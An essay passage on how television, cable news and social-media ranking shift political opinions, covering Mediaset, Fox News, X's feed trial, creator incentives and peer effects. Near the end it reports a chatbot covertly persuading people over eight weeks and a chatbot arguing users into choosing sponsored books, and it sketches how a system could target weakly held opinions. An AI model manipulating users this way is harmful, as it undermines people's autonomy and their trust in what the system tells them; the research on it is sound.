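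Early exposure to the network had lasting consequences of two kinds, so its effect on votes presumably did not depend on people remembering game shows from 1984. Older viewers became attached to the network and went on to watch its news, which favoured Berlusconi. People who had early access as children did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy as adults and were less interested in politics, and his party was most popular among voters like that. When the advantage for Berlusconi's party disappeared in 2013, the places with early access gave more support to a new populist party, so the effect was not just fondness for Berlusconi.

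Researchers in the United States have studied Fox News, whose slanted news is closer to a political feed. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000 where cable companies had introduced the channel. They could not tell whether the gain would last, because viewers might learn to allow for the channel's bias. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, followed the channel's influence up to 2020 and found that it had moved Americans' ideology and party identification to the right.

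Seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm did not detectably change party identification. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. The Fox News results are consistent with that, and they also show that a media source can keep its influence for two decades. But Fox News supplies new stories and arguments every day, so its influence is mostly persuasion, and viewers choose to keep watching.

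Estimates of the total effect over many years depend heavily on the model. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that watching Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, because of its position in the channel list, raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among those viewers. The paper then modeled how people choose slanted news and how their ideology changes as they watch. Mother Jones' *Without Fox News Republicans Would Be in a World of Hurt* (2017) pointed out that by this model, the Republican candidate in 2008 would have won 39.4% of the vote without the channel, about six points less than he did. The magazine found that hard to believe, because it would mean that without Fox News, Democrats should have held the White House continuously since 1992. Models that project small measured effects over many years can easily go wrong in this way.

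### What a small average shift means for a population

A small effect on each person can still change how many people hold a view. Suppose people's views follow a bell curve, and everyone above some point on it supports a policy. If the whole curve moves 0.12 SD towards support, support rises from 50% to Φ(0.12) ≈ 55%. The share of people more than 2 SD above the original average grows from 2.3% to 3.0%. That is about a third more people with extreme views, or roughly 700,000 in a country with 100 million users.

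If the true effect on X is nearer the bottom of its interval, at 0.04 SD, support rises only to 51.6% and the extreme group to 2.5%. The change in an electorate is smaller still, because many voters don't use the platform. If one voter in five does, a gain of 5 points among users is a gain of 1 point overall, about as much as early access to Mediaset produced. That could still decide a close election if shifts on issues carried over into votes.

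The same average can also come from an uneven shift. If four fifths of users don't move and the rest move by 0.6 SD, the average is still 0.12 SD. Support for the policy rises to about 54.5%, slightly less than if everyone had moved equally, but the extreme group grows more, to 3.4%. A trial large enough to measure the average can easily be far too small to distinguish an even shift from an uneven one.

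About three quarters of the participants on X were already using the algorithmic feed when the trial began, so most of any shift it causes has probably already happened. The result for people who switched it off suggests that removing the algorithm would not quickly undo the change.

### How creators respond to ranking

When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone in the trial still sees posts from the same pool. If ranking has altered what people write, it has altered the pool for both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them doesn't capture that change. Suppose 15% of the posts in a chronological feed are hostile, compared with 20% in an algorithmic one. The trial measures a difference of 5 percentage points. But if only 10% of posts would be hostile had no algorithm rewarded hostility, the full effect of the algorithm is 10 points.

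In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He argues that this explains how serious harm could coexist with the mixed results of the trials.

Some evidence supports each step. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, report that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts get likes, even when the posts are inaccurate. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, cites research showing that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts got more attention. According to *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), some creators believe that algorithms favour provocative content and adjust what they make accordingly. Ranking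 can therefore influence creators through their beliefs about what it rewards, even if those beliefs are wrong.

The best causal evidence comes from newspapers. Shen (2025) compared the headlines that American newspapers ran online with those they printed, and found the online ones more negative and more partisan. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in its feeds. Afterwards, the papers' online headlines moved significantly closer to their printed ones in political slant. The gap in negativity did not change, which suggests that it had some other cause, perhaps that readers click on negative headlines. The study depends on a single date, so other events that summer might have contributed to the shift in slant.

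Readers' own tastes may explain much of what critics blame on ranking. NYU Stern describes research that found similar patterns of engagement on very different platforms, including some that don't rank by engagement. It is also unclear whether a worse supply of posts has misled people much. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two large panel surveys with records of people's online activity and found no significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones as they used social media more. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a trial that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users and detected no change in beliefs or attitudes. Neither study could detect a change that had reached everyone, including people who rarely use social media but read the same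 newspapers.

The same incentives could also improve what people post. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that recommends only posts above a minimum quality. In the model, able creators make just enough effort to reach the minimum, and less able ones drop out. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt.

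### Friends and opposing messages

People also influence each other. Anvari and colleagues describe an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users, in which messages encouraging people to vote affected whether they and their close friends voted. The experiment was about turnout, but opinions could spread in a similar way.

If people adopt a fraction c of the average shift among their friends, who in turn adopt a fraction of theirs, a direct effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c) once everyone has the same feed. At a c of 0.2, an effect of 0.12 SD becomes 0.15 SD, and at 0.5 it becomes 0.24 SD. Trials mostly miss this extra effect because few of a participant's friends are taking part. Nobody has measured c for feeds, and it may shrink as more people join in. In a 1969 experiment that Anvari and colleagues cite, passers-by were more likely to look up at an empty sky when others were doing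 so, but increasing the group beyond five people made little further difference.

Opposing campaigns limit how much small effects add up. A trial of one campaign measures its effect while everything else stays the same, but outside the trial its opponents campaign too. If one side shifts opinion by 0.020 SD a week and the other shifts it back by 0.018 SD, the net shift is only 0.002 SD a week. Even if 99% of the accumulated shift carries over from each week to the next (ρ = 0.99), the total levels off at 0.2 SD, compared with 2.0 SD without opposition.

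People who have heard one side for years can still respond to the other. The Dominion Post describes an experiment in September 2020 that paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. They became 5 points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their earlier views had evidently depended in part on continuing to hear one side, as we would expect if ρ were fairly low.

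### Who is most easily moved

Repetition should have the most effect on people who know little about a subject, as it did with invented candidates and unfamiliar words. Children have the fewest settled preferences and the most years ahead of them, but the political trials studied adults. In Italy, the effect of early access to Mediaset was close to 10 percentage points among people who had been under 10 at the time and similarly large among those who had been 55 or older, compared with about 1 point overall. These two groups also watched the most television, so the larger effects partly reflect more exposure.

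But children don't seem to be especially susceptible to repetition, since Bornstein found weaker mere exposure effects in children than in adults. The Italian results suggest a different risk, which is that hours of entertainment may have replaced activities that would have taught children more. The effects on their politics appeared many years later, so a trial that surveyed their political views after seven weeks would have found nothing.

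Researchers know less about which adults are influenced most than the size of this literature might suggest. For instance, PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* reports that Ash and colleagues wrote that future work could examine whether Fox News mainly influences Republican-leaning or older voters.

### Influence by design

The evidence mostly concerns unplanned influence. X's algorithm probably shifted opinions as a by-product of optimizing for engagement, and Berlusconi did not intend to enter politics when Mediaset was showing films in 1984. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* distinguishes campaigns that deliberately spread polarizing content from ranking systems that amplify it because people react to it. A system built to change what people want might have much larger effects.

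Such a system could choose people with weak opinions, vary the wording so that they didn't tire of it, and stop when they had heard enough. It could also make the effects last longer. If s is the weekly push and ρ is the fraction of the effect that carries over from one week to the next, the eventual total is s/(1 − ρ), so raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it, as doubling s would. Persuading someone to follow three activists might therefore achieve more than showing her thirty of their posts.

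It might also do the platform little harm. The algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD). The Pandora trials give a reason not to rely on such figures, since people who dislike a change may take a year to leave.

So far, though, deliberate attempts to influence people have not clearly had larger effects than unintended influence. Four of the five algorithms in that trial were designed to reduce polarization, and together the five changed it by 0.027 SD. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed opinion by 0.034 SD. Advertisers have tried for decades to make repetition effective, with small effects on sales of established brands. X's algorithm, which was apparently not designed to change anyone's politics, changed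 opinions by 0.12 SD, although that estimate is less certain and covers different questions.

None of these systems learned from its own results, because the researchers fixed the rules in advance. A platform could instead keep adjusting its ranking according to how people's attitudes changed, but it would have to measure those attitudes, and clicks are a poor guide to them. To tell reliably which of two rankings moves people 0.02 SD further, it would need survey answers from about 39,000 people for each ranking. A large platform could collect that many, but it would learn slowly, and it could hardly tailor its methods to individuals whose changes it can't detect.

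The deliberate attempts at influence that clearly worked better relied on argument. Readers chose sponsored books 61% of the time when a chatbot argued for the books and 27% of the time when it only listed them first. A system trying to change people's preferences would probably also argue, and use repetition mainly to make sure people saw its arguments.
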